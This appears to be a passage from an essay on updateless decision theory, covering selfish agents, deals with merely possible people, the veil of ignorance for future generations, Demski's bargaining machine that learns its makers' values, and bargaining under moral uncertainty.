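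Suppose A follows the last design. When it sees that it is A, it stops caring about B. When it sees that the coin has made it strong, it stops caring about the A who would have been weak. By the time it holds the pot, it cares about nobody who would benefit from its policy of sharing. Dai points out that this agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and so does the agent that values only its perceptions. Both would want to change themselves if they thought about it beforehand. The agent with the built-in description does not have this problem, but Dai thought humans could not be like that, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

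An agent whose values have been changing in this way could freeze them as they are now. Dai thinks an AI of this kind would do so, because freezing is the best way to serve its current values. A human might instead regard the changes as a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier state. Anyone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish, since they cared about everyone then. A human might also keep updating, because they value a way of making decisions that does not feel too alien. Dai did not know which to recommend.

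The choice matters a great deal to the weak party.

| What A does with its values | Whom A cares about when it holds the pot | What A hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps updating them | A, if strong | 0 |
| Freezes them after seeing that it is strong | A, if strong | 0 |
| Freezes them after learning that it is A, but before the toss | A, strong or weak | 50 if B's policy is linked to A's, otherwise 0 |
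| Rewinds them to before its first observation | A and B equally | 50, linked or not |

*The last two rows assume square-root utility, and the last also assumes that A's and B's utilities count equally.*

An agent that rewinds all the way does not need a link to B, because it cares about B directly. It shares out of altruism rather than to secure better treatment for itself in the other position. It also needs some way to compare its own utility with B's. The even split appears in both of the last rows, but it results from a bargain in only one of them.

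Several people in the discussion doubted that selfishness was so puzzling. One argued that we feel only our own pleasures and pains because we are connected only to our own nervous systems. Dai answered that this describes an agent that values its own perceptions, and gave a second example of the problem such an agent faces. Before being copied, an egoist learns that one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. The egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, because it might become either copy. But the copy, being an egoist, will take the one unit for itself. This example is more persuasive than counterfactual mugging, since both copies exist and nobody has to care about what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

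Another commenter thought that an agent can refer to itself without a detailed description of itself. The same memory address can hold different data on different computers, and "me" likewise refers to whoever is thinking it. This seems right, and it weakens Dai's reason for saying that humans cannot have fixed selfish values, but it leaves open whether "me" includes the version of the agent that would have been weak. Others appealed to evolution, which favours creatures that look after themselves. Dai replied that he was taking that for granted and asking how selfishness works as a way of making decisions, and what this implies about what we should value.

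Dai was still unsatisfied in 2023, when he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that updateless decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents have no values that refer to "me", although humans seem to have them. One reply was that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that a rational agent's copies would negotiate shared values. This is a good answer for an agent that expects to be copied, but it offers less to one that is already a copy and knows that it is the lucky one.

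### Selfish and altruistic copies with the same coupon

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) shows how much the answer depends on people's values by varying only those values. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Without knowing how the coin landed, each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if it landed tails. Because they are identical, they all make the same decision.

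Suppose the price is 60p. A person who cares equally about everyone the machine creates counts a loss of 60p on heads and two gains of 40p on tails:

½ × (−0.60) + ½ × (2 × 0.40) = +0.10.

They buy the coupon. A selfish person counts only one gain on tails:

½ × (−0.60) + ½ × 0.40 = −0.10.

The altruist will pay up to 67p and the selfish person up to 50p, although they have the same information and use the same odds. Neither is wrong about the probability, and they differ only in whose gains they count.

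The calculation for the selfish person assumes that, on heads, they care about whoever the machine creates, since that person would be identical to them. Armstrong calls this psychological selfishness. A physically selfish person cares only about one particular body, which has an even chance of not existing if the coin lands heads. They give no weight to what happens if it doesn't exist, so their expected loss on heads is halved. They should therefore buy the coupon at 60p, or at any price up to 67p, as the altruist should. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents able to change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

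Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this reasoning to agents that are not identical. It relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. For example, if both players in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will make the same choice, both cooperate and the belief is true, but if both believe they will make opposite choices, both defect and the belief is false. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then chooses the best policy given that linking.

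In the pot example, "whichever of us is strong will hand over 50" is a belief of this kind, and so is "A will hand over 20 when strong, and B will hand over 60". The second arrangement gives A an expected utility of 8.35 and B 5.40, both more than the 3.87 each would get without cooperating. Two different agents could arrive at this arrangement, though two copies of one program never could. Armstrong accepts that his theory is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing the gains.

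## A deal with someone you might have been

Two agents that share a pot both exist, but in a 2017 post on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong considered a deal between two parties when only one of them will ever exist. A predictor that never lies tells you there was an even chance that someone else would have been born in your place, with values you find alien and stupid. Behind a veil that hid which of you would exist, the two of you might have agreed that whoever was born would partly serve the other's values. Armstrong thinks you have no reason to serve them now that you know you exist.

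### Insurance that arrives too late

He first argues that an agent would want to become updateless because it profits from doing so. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects, recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. But an agent that follows this theory and hears about the problem before the prediction will rewrite itself to take only the closed box, since that causes the predictor to fill it. If the agent also recognises that its choice is tied to predictions made in the past, it will rewrite itself to take only the closed box in every such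 problem.

Counterfactual mugging gives an agent the same motive, but only if it thinks about the problem before the coin lands. Armstrong replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 is 323. For a moment the agent doesn't know the product and could commit to paying, but it would do better to calculate the product first. He sees no more reason to commit because of an old uncertainty about a coin than because of a brief one about multiplication.

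Most agents have time to change before they meet a mugger, and the members of the insurance pool could have signed before their tests, but no agent can change before it exists. As Armstrong puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." From your first moment you already have your own values, and serving the other person's values would leave you worse off by your own, because that person will never be able to return the favour.

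He has a fallback argument for anyone who suspects that an ideal updateless agent should honour the deal anyway. An agent that did not honour it would never gain by starting to, so it would never want to start. Humans are not ideal updateless agents, so they need not honour such deals or build agents that do.

### When the deal would pay after all

Armstrong allows some exceptions in which keeping the deal benefits you again. For example, someone might have simulated both possible agents before creating either, and let them negotiate. Suppose that under the deal you lose 10 units of what you value if you are the one who exists, and gain 30 if the other agent exists and keeps its side. A simulated agent still has an even chance of being the one created, so it expects to gain 10 by agreeing. A real agent loses 10 by agreeing. If you can't tell which you are, you should agree only when you think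 you are more likely to be the simulation.

A large network of agents might also have committed to such deals and be willing to enforce them, so that refusing could leave an agent worse off than complying. Armstrong doesn't count this against his argument, since an agent that complies for this reason is responding to the network and owes nothing to the person who was never born. The exception also leaves unclear how the network began, because its first members had nobody to enforce the deal on them.

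The last exception depends on modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as this one. If that is true, and you care about what happens in worlds where you never existed, you could gain from trading with the people who live there. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade. For the purposes of trade, he sees no difference between another world and a part of our own universe that we can never reach.

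### How much weight a possible agent gets

In a companion post on LessWrong, Armstrong works out how much two agents should do for each other when either might not exist. Agent 1 exists with probability p₁ and wants to maximise U₁, and agent 2 exists with probability p₂ and wants to maximise U₂. Each can raise the other's utility by lowering its own, and each extra unit it gives lowers its own utility by more than the last.

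In the model he calls "waiting souls", disembodied representatives of the two utilities negotiate before the universe begins. They could count both utilities equally, but then an agent with a one in a billion chance of existing would have as much say as one that was certain to exist, and would lose all of it if its chance fell to zero. Armstrong thinks it better for them to maximise

p₁U₁ + p₂U₂,

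which is a Harsanyi sum except that the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

Let p₁ be 0.8 and p₂ be 0.2. When agent 1 exists, each unit of utility it gives to agent 2 adds 0.2 to the sum, and each unit it gives up subtracts 0.8. It should therefore keep giving until it would lose 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, units of its own utility to give agent 2 one more. Agent 2 should keep giving until it would lose 0.8/0.2, or 4, units to give agent 1 one more, so the unlikely agent has to treat the likely agent's utility as four times as important as its own. Both utilities count whether or not their owners exist, so agent 1 would serve agent 2's values even in a universe where agent 2 never exists.

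The "existing souls" model drops that feature. A utility counts only if its owner exists at some point, so the representatives maximise

I₁U₁ + I₂U₂,

where I₁ is 1 if agent 1 exists and 0 if it does not, and likewise for I₂. Once agent 1 exists, it knows that I₁ is 1. The probability that I₂ is 1 is then the chance that both exist divided by the chance that agent 1 does. If their existence is independent, this is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2, so agent 1 gives agent 2's utility a weight of 0.2. Agent 2 gives agent 1's utility a weight of 0.16/0.2, or 0.8. If the two can never coexist, the chance that both exist is 0 and neither does anything for the other.

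Armstrong also mentions a mixed version that counts only the utilities of agents that exist and multiplies them by p₁ and p₂, so it favours the likelier agent twice.

| What the parties maximise | Weight agent 1 gives to agent 2 | Weight agent 2 gives to agent 1 | Weight each gives the other if exactly one exists, with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Existing souls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
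| Existing souls, weighted by probability | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0 |

*The two middle columns assume that agent 1 exists with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2, independently.*

The last column covers the person who might have been born instead of you. Under waiting souls, you should care about that person's values as much as your own, and under existing souls you can ignore them. The waiting-souls answer becomes very strange if the other person's values are the exact opposite of yours, because the two utilities cancel out and you have no reason to do anything. No bargain would have led to this result, because any change that helps one of you hurts the other, so no agreement could have benefited both representatives.

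### Why unlikely partners trade less

If we count only agents that exist, the gains from trade fall quickly as their existence becomes less certain. Suppose that giving *x* units lowers an agent's utility by *x*²/2 and receiving *x* units raises it by *x*. If both agents are certain to exist, each gives 1 unit and receives 1, for a gain of 0.5. If each instead exists with probability 0.5, independently, an agent that exists gives 0.5 units and loses 0.125. It receives 0.5 units half the time, or 0.25 on average, so its expected gain is 0.125.

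Halving the chance of having a partner has cut the gain to a quarter, because a partner is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if it does. Armstrong calls this the double decrease. Anything else that makes partners scarcer or less reliable has a similar effect. The double decrease doesn't happen under waiting souls, because if both probabilities fall together, p₂/p₁ stays at 1 and each agent that exists still gives a full unit.

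With unequal chances, one agent can lose by taking part. Under existing souls with the same costs, agent 1 gives 0.2 units and agent 2 gives 0.8. If agent 1 exists, it gains 0.14 on average, but if agent 2 exists, it loses 0.16, because it gives a lot and gets little back. Armstrong describes agents that join only if they will actually gain, with no trade as their disagreement point. Such an agent 2 would refuse these terms. Both would gain if each gave 0.2 units (0.02 for agent 1 and 0.14 for agent 2), but they would have to settle on those terms without talking.

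In another LessWrong post, Armstrong discusses a further problem for an agent whose existence was very unlikely. Agents it can never contact have only a statistical picture of who might exist, so they cannot learn that it exists and will do little for it. It also has less reason to do anything for them. In his example, one human out of many gets to decide what humanity will do for distant agents, and by coincidence this person's way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. The distant agents based their decisions on what humans are generally like, so this person can defect without changing how they treat humanity. A community can't plan to exploit this loophole, because deliberately choosing such a person would make the choice predictable.

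### Whether anyone has to sign

Armstrong's argument treats updateless choice as something an agent adopts because it benefits from doing so. The algorithm in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* has no step for adopting it, so an agent that ran the algorithm from the start would not need to have agreed to a deal earlier. It would need only a prior that gave some probability to the world where the other person was born.

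Take the deal that costs 10 and brings 30. If the other person's policy mirrors yours, honouring the deal is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 30 = 10

under an even prior, so an updateless agent honours it. The 30 measures how much better your values do in a world you never entered. If you don't care about that world, the second term is 0 and the deal is worth −5. Armstrong's exception for modal realists already covers people who care about such worlds, but it requires the worlds to be real. An updateless agent doesn't need that, because it still goes by its even prior.

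So the missing signature matters less than it seems to. Armstrong and an updateless agent disagree about whether to care about a world that one knows is not the actual one. His argument does show that an agent that starts out updateful, and changes only when it benefits from changing, will never come to honour these deals. But it gives an agent that has honoured them from the start no reason to stop, since by that agent's prior, it would lose 10 on average by stopping.

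Other philosophers have also disagreed about how much it matters that an agent could not commit itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If Meacham is right, Armstrong cannot excuse refusal just by pointing out that nobody can commit to a deal before being born. But refusal in Armstrong's case also has no obvious victim. If both possible people would refuse, each is worse off on average behind the veil, but the one who is born loses nothing by it.

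An updateless agent also needs a prior that includes the other person, and few people will have considered that they might have been born with some particular set of alien values. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss what an agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had and follows the policy it should have committed to at the start. That starting point can be purely hypothetical, so this version doesn't require a moment when the deal is signed either.

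They illustrate a cost of open-mindedness with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. Alice loses 1 if she alone swerves and 10 if they crash. The other driver can predict what she will do, and a normal driver swerves if she never would. But there may also be a crazy type of driver who never swerves. If Alice thinks the chance of meeting one is above one in ten, she does better to swerve when the other driver keeps going. If she has never thought of the crazy type, a normal driver can keep going just to make her think of it, and she will then swerve.

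Macé and colleagues still prefer open-mindedness, because an open-minded agent follows the policy that is best according to its improved prior. In Armstrong's case, open-mindedness would give anyone who wanted certain values served a motive to tell you that you might have been born with those values. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values.

### Parties whose existence depends on what they choose

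Both of Armstrong's models assume that the agents' choices don't affect who exists. A generation deciding how much to save for its descendants can't assume this, because saving changes who will be born. Rawls wanted parties behind the veil to choose a principle of saving, and Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, show how easily the veil fails for that choice.

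Suppose the first generation can consume everything and have no children, which gives each member a standard of living of 5. Or it can save and live at 1, so that a second generation of the same size lives at 13. Parties who believe their choice will cause one of these outcomes can reason as follows. The second generation will exist only if we choose to save. Our own existence can't depend on our choice, because we already exist. So we must be the first generation, and we should consume everything.

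One response is to forbid the option of not saving, because choosing it would tell the parties which generation they belong to. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the veil should keep people from learning what distinguishes them from others. If the parties choose not to save, everyone who ever lives belongs to the first generation, so knowing this gives nobody an advantage. Gustafsson and Mogensen also reject giving merely possible people a place behind the veil, because this would give a say to people whom the principles will never govern and would require comparing a life with never existing, which may not make sense. The same objections apply to Armstrong's waiting souls.

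In *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, Gustafsson (2019) nevertheless claims to show that a reasonable ethical theory must consider the interests of merely possible future people. This is easier to accept about people whom a choice might still bring into existence than about someone whose only chance to exist has passed.

In their own solution, the parties treat their choice only as evidence about which principle governs society, not as its cause. They follow evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the option it would most like to learn it will choose. (In Newcomb's problem, this means taking only the closed box.) A party that chooses to save learns that there are two generations and that it could be in either. If these are equally likely, its expected standard of living is 7. A party that chooses not to save learns that it is in the first generation, with a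 standard of living of 5. Each party therefore prefers to save, and it can't infer beforehand from its choice which generation it is in.

The choice counts as evidence because Rawls assumed that everyone, in every generation, complies with the principles the parties choose. He worried that selfish parties who know they all belong to one generation would have no reason to save, since earlier generations either saved or did not and nothing can change that. On the evidential view, they do have a reason, because choosing to save is evidence that their ancestors saved.

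In *The good news about just saving*, a talk on the same idea, Mogensen argues that Rawls's parties already reason this way. Rawls lets them ignore the possibility of disagreement because they are all in the same situation and will choose alike. Suppose two parties each get 5 if both choose one principle, 8 if both choose another, and 0 if they disagree. An evidential reasoner compares 5 with 8 and chooses the second principle. A causal reasoner who thinks the other party has a 90% chance of choosing the first compares expected payoffs of 4.5 and 0.8 and chooses the first. Under other assumptions, causal parties could agree, but Mogensen argues that being alike is not enough to rule out disagreement.

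### When chance decides who is born

The parties can't work out from evidential reasoning how likely they are to be in a generation that might never exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen change the example so that, if the first generation saves, the second has only a 50% chance of existing. They then compare three ways of calculating what saving is worth to a party.

| What the party treats as equally likely | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
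|---|---|---|
| Belonging to either generation, given that it exists | 7 | 5 |
| Each of the three positions a person could occupy | 5 | 5 |
| Either result of the chance event, then each generation that exists | 4 | 5 |

They favour the last method, which amounts to maximising expected average well-being. The other methods can lead the parties through a series of choices to a result that is worse for everyone. In their example against the first method, the parties begin by choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option gives a single generation a well-being of 2 or 10, depending on chance. The risky option gives it 11 if chance goes well. If chance goes badly, the parties choose again, this time between a single generation with 3 and a first generation with 7 followed by a second with 1.

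The best plan for the first generation is to take the risky option and then, if things go badly, to choose 3. The first generation then gets 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10, so it is better off however chance turns out. But a party using the first method would not stick to this plan. At the second choice it would compare an average of 4 with 3 and create the second generation. Foreseeing this, it values the risky option at 5, the average of 9 for the first generation and 1 for the second, and takes the safe option, which it values at 6. If it maximised expected average well-being, it would choose the risky option, worth 7.5. A similar sequence of choices also causes trouble for the method that treats the three positions as equally likely.

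The rule Gustafsson and Mogensen prefer also has a drawback, since it sometimes selects an option that gives every generation less expected well-being, given that it exists, than another option would. They argue that this need not trouble the parties, because choosing an option also changes how likely a party is to be in each generation. Many philosophers reject average utilitarianism on other grounds too. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that parties pursuing their own interests have no reason to be moved by ethical objections, but concede that these objections may count against the whole approach.

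The average includes only your well-being in the actual world, and would have included only your replacement's if they had been born instead. As long as nobody's well-being depends on a world they are not in, spending resources here on the replacement's behalf doesn't raise the average in either world. Gustafsson and Mogensen's parties therefore don't insure against never existing, though they would save for a second generation with an even chance of existing if its standard of living were above 17. Those possible descendants can gain from the saving if they are born, but nothing you do can now benefit the person who would have taken your place.

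## One machine that does not yet know which values are its own

Armstrong's possible person had values that you know are not yours. *Geometric UDT* (Abram Demski, 2025) considers a machine that could turn out to have either of two sets of values and must choose a policy before it finds out which. Demski starts from the beliefs that a superintelligent machine should be updateless and that it should learn what people value, because human values are too complicated for anyone to write down. These beliefs seem to clash because learning sounds like updating, which an updateless machine never does.

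In the simplest case there is no clash. The machine's makers value either puppies or rainbows, and the machine considers the two equally likely. It will learn which within three seconds of being switched on. In the rainbow world, where the makers value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In the puppy world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and filling it with rainbows is worth nothing.

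| Policy | Worth if the makers value puppies | Worth if they value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make what the makers value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what they do not value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The updateless machine learns what its makers value and makes it, just as an updateful machine would.

### Values that reach into the other world

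The table assumes that each value system counts only what happens in its own world. Demski calls a value system a "nosy neighbor" if it also counts what happens in worlds where the makers have other values. Nosy puppy-lovers want the machine to make puppies both in their own world and in the world where they love rainbows instead.

It isn't obvious that anyone could have such values. When Demski raised the idea earlier, cousin_it gave the example of a machine that values paperclips even in the world where it values staples, and was not sure how that made sense. Demski answers that the other world doesn't have to exist, as long as the actual world contains facts about what the machine would have done there. For instance, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Even without a simulation, if mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics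 already includes a good enough description of both worlds. The Game of Life, for example, is a mathematical grid whose patterns evolve by fixed rules, and people who care about puppy-shaped patterns in it, whether or not any computer displays them, have nosy values.

Beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose a powerful being in the puppy world simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the machine does there. The makers then have a reason to care about the rainbow world even if they value only puppies in their own world. This is counterfactual mugging again, with puppies in place of money.

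Now suppose both value systems are nosy and give the other world exactly as much weight as their own. If the makers value puppies, a policy of always making puppies is worth 90 for each world, or 180 in total.

| Policy | Worth if the makers value puppies | Worth if they value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what the makers value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
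| Make what they do not value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The updateless machine always makes rainbows. If its makers value puppies, it will know this within three seconds and will still never make one.

### How averaging can leave a value system with nothing

The machine maximises a Harsanyi sum in which each value system has a weight of one half. Filling either world with rainbows adds 50 to the sum, and filling it with puppies adds 45. These amounts don't depend on the world, so learning what the makers value gives the machine no reason to act differently. It did have a reason in the first case, because rainbows in the puppy world added nothing.

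The result is all or nothing because utility is linear in the amount made, so the value system that gets even slightly more utility from the same resources receives all of them. With square-root utility, as in the pot example, the machine would devote about 47% of the two worlds' resources to puppies.

As with the pot, the result also depends on the scale of each party's numbers. If we multiply the puppy-lover's numbers by 1.2, a universe of puppies is worth 108, so the machine always makes puppies and a rainbow-lover would get nothing. Behind the veil, each value system has an equal chance of being the true one, but it may get nothing even if it is.

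### Letting the hypotheses bargain

The machine could give nosy value systems zero probability, but Demski is reluctant because human values may well be nosy. The proposal is to treat the hypotheses about the makers' values as parties to a bargain.

The first step is to divide the machine's prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Next comes a disagreement point, and Demski uses the policy π_b that an updateful machine would follow. This could mean choosing the best act given the evidence. It could also mean Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis gets more control as it becomes more probable. Finally, the machine chooses the policy π that maximises

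[E(u | H₁, π) − E(u | H₁, π_b)] × [E(u | H₂, π) − E(u | H₂, π_b)] × …

where E(u | H, π) is the average utility of following π if H is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution with hypotheses in place of people. Whichever hypothesis is true, the makers should do at least as well as if they had built an updateful machine.

The formula needs the condition, already part of Nash's rule, that the machine consider only policies that do at least as well as the disagreement point under every hypothesis. Otherwise, as one commenter noticed, a policy that was terrible under both hypotheses could win, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

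With the original numbers, the updateful policy is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Suppose the machine instead moves a share *a* of the puppy world's resources into rainbows and a share *b* of the rainbow world's into puppies. The two gains are

90 × (b − a) and 100 × (a − b).

If one is positive, the other is negative, so there are no gains to share. The updateful policy therefore stays in place, and the makers get what they value.

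The updateful policy is only one of several equally good policies, however. Both gains are zero for every policy in which *a* equals *b*, including the policy of always making what the makers do not value, so Demski's rule ranks that policy equal to obeying the makers. This odd tie disappears if each value system gives the other world even slightly less weight than its own, because then every change to the updateful policy leaves at least one value system worse off.

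### When both can gain

Suppose each world is better at making what the other world's makers want. The puppy world can make 90 puppies or 140 rainbows, and the rainbow world can make 100 rainbows or 120 puppies. A puppy-lover values every puppy at 1 and a rainbow-lover values every rainbow at 1, whichever world it is in.

| Policy | Worth if the makers value puppies | Worth if they value rainbows | Gains over the updateful policy |
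|---|---|---|---|
| Make what the makers value | 90 | 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Swap: rainbows in the puppy world, puppies in the rainbow world | 120 | 140 | 30 and 40 |
| Always make puppies | 210 | 0 | 120 and −100 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 240 | −90 and 140 |

The swap has the highest product of gains, 1,200. Swapping only half of each world's resources would give gains of 15 and 20, with a product of 300.

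In the puppy world, the machine learns that its makers love puppies and still fills the universe with rainbows. This benefits the makers only if they care as much about 120 puppies in a world that isn't theirs as about puppies they could see. If they do, this is an acausal trade, like the one between the agents who needed time and space, and an updateful machine would not make it.

With even odds, plain averaging also selects the swap, which is worth 130 on average against 120 for always making rainbows. The two methods give different results if the odds shift slightly toward rainbows. If rainbows have a probability of 55%, always making rainbows is worth 0.55 × 240 = 132, and swapping is worth 0.45 × 120 + 0.55 × 140 = 131. A machine that used averaging would give up all 120 puppies to raise the average by 1. Under Demski's formula, which leaves the odds out of the product, the machine still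 swaps.

*Geometric UDT* also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. The result then depends less on how one divides the prior into hypotheses, and it changes more gradually with the odds than it does under averaging. At 55% the machine still swaps completely. At 70% it moves about 5% of the rainbow world's resources back into rainbows, for a total of about 113 puppies and 145 rainbows. Measuring utility in smaller units makes every gain larger than 1 without changing which policy wins, so the powers don't favour the less probable hypothesis when gains are below 1, as one commenter worried they would.

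### Honest and fair priors

An agent that bargains in this way is still following updateless choice exactly under some prior. Complete class theorems, the subject of Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), show that any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses. Demski calls the odds the machine actually believes its *honest prior*, and the weights that would lead to the bargained policy its *fair prior*.

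In the example with 55% on rainbows, the honest prior gives puppies 45%. The swap has the highest average under any prior that gives puppies between about 45.5% and 61%, so a small change to the honest prior is enough to save the puppies.

With the original numbers, the fair prior for puppies is 10/19, or about 53%. A world full of puppies then adds as much to the sum as a world full of rainbows, and all four policies tie. Demski argues that the honest prior risks ignoring the makers' true values completely and that the fair prior does not. Here, though, the fair prior only permits the machine to obey its makers, because always making rainbows scores just as well.

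A remark by cousin_it about two AIs merging into one explains why. The merged agent should maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, but if the possible deals lie along a straight line, the merger will involve a coin toss to decide which kind of maximiser to become. The deals in the original puppy case lie along a straight line. A machine that tossed a fair coin and then made only puppies or only rainbows, whatever it learned about its makers, would score 90 and 100 on average under the two hypotheses. Under the bargain, this counts as no worse than obeying, although the machine has an even chance of ignoring the makers altogether.

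### What the guarantee costs

Demski's earlier essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* listed this kind of bargaining as an open problem and pointed out that it is hard to apply to counterfactual mugging. The version of the agent that pays gains nothing by paying, and the version that benefits has nothing to offer in return. So if the hypotheses are "heads" and "tails", the agent will refuse to pay. Demski suggested, without working it out, that paying could sometimes be part of a larger bargain.

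The same thing happens to the pot. Suppose A and B have linked policies, and A treats "I am strong" and "I am weak" as the hypotheses, with no deal as the disagreement point. Maximising the product of gains gives the strong position 86 units and the weak one 14, the same split as when the parties bargained knowing their positions. If A instead treats its position as an ordinary chance event that both hypotheses about its values allow for, the even split returns. Bargaining protects each hypothesis by restoring the outside option that the veil removed. The split therefore depends on which uncertainties count as parties, and Demski's formula doesn't settle which ones should.

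There is a good case for treating the makers' values differently from their luck. Someone who pays a premium and loses the toss has still followed a policy that was good by their own values. But if a puppy-lover's machine makes only rainbows, it has put values that nobody turned out to have ahead of the puppy-lover's own.

### Is always making rainbows a mistake?

A commenter on Demski's post thought that, on the stated assumptions, if which world is actual makes no difference to either value system, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. The commenter suspected that this seems wrong only because real people are different and want the machine to follow some good process for working out what they value. A machine built for them would follow that process rather than average over the possible answers.

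Demski replied that "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" could mean two things. If it is the best description of what we want, the machine should make rainbows. If it describes our uncertainty about our true values, the best thing for us is to have those values satisfied, whichever they are, and bargaining comes close to that. The commenter asked whether nosiness undoes the distinction, since someone with either set of values would want to impose them on the world where the other set is true.

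Demski conceded that the usual argument for learning people's values assumes that those values are not nosy. The remaining disagreement was whether an agent should maximise the average over its explicit uncertainty, or take an option it knows is better by its true values without knowing what those values are. Demski compared the second approach to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever the true quantity is.

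This is a fair description of the dispute, but the guarantee is weaker than Demski's reply suggests. Bargaining never does worse than the updateful policy, whichever values are true, but it can do worse than always making rainbows. With the original numbers, nosy rainbow-lovers get 200 from always making rainbows and only 100 from the bargain. The bargain guarantees the makers at least 90 whichever values are true, while always making rainbows gets them either 200 or nothing. Choosing the bargain for that reason means giving the worst case more weight than averaging does, which is what Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about.

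Another commenter proposed a simpler fix, which was not to give the machine nosy values. It should aim to make its own outputs, rather than all of reality, match what it observes people to want. That would restore the first table, where obeying scores highest, at 95. It would also override the makers' wishes if they did care about other worlds, and Demski was unwilling to rule out nosy values because they might.

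### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

The product of gains fails if two of the hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose that, in the swap example, there is also a small chance that the makers want as many statues as possible and an equally small chance that they want as few as possible. The swap doesn't affect the number of statues, so the gain under both new hypotheses is zero. The product is now 30 × 40 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the updateful policy. The machine therefore has no reason to swap, although swapping is better under two hypotheses and worse under none.

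A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair of hypotheses is enough to block every trade, and Demski confirmed that it is, because no policy can make one member of the pair better off without making the other worse off. Weighting the gains by probability does not help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even two hypotheses with a one in a million chance each could block every trade. Leaving out any hypothesis that cannot gain would solve the problem of the statues but not that of a puppy-hater, whom the swap makes worse off by raising the number of puppies from 90 to 120.

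Demski also considers a set of hypotheses so broad that for every utility function it also contains the negative, which he expects to be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses. Every policy is then Pareto-optimal, because a policy that does better on one utility function does worse on its negative. Demski suggests requiring the policy to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values. This may work, but someone has to choose the coalition, and the requirement doesn't protect hypotheses outside it.

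### Bargaining between moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is correct face a similar choice. The most popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest average score across the theories. This runs into the same difficulty as the updateless machine, because the theories may not share a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead treat the theories as bargainers. They maximise the product of the theories' gains, with each gain raised to the power of the probability the person gives that theory, as in Demski's second version.

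A disagreement point is harder to find under moral uncertainty. Demski's machine will soon know its makers' values, so the updateful policy is a natural choice. But no observation is likely to settle how much animal suffering matters compared with human poverty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also say that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The candidates include the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of choosing the action equals its probability. If no evidence is expected, Thompson sampling would amount to the lottery.

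One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples closely resembles the puppies and rainbows. James has a fixed budget to divide between relieving poverty and helping animals, and he doesn't know how to compare the two. If each theory's value rises linearly with spending, maximising the average gives the whole budget to one cause unless the two tie. If the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, bargaining divides the budget in proportion to the theories' probabilities, so if one theory has a probability of 60%, its preferred cause gets 60% of the money. Many people are drawn to a split like this, but a weighted coin toss that gives everything to one cause would satisfy the bargain equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the toss. They count this against bargaining, and the objection also applies to Demski's machine,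 as the coin toss between puppies and rainbows shows.

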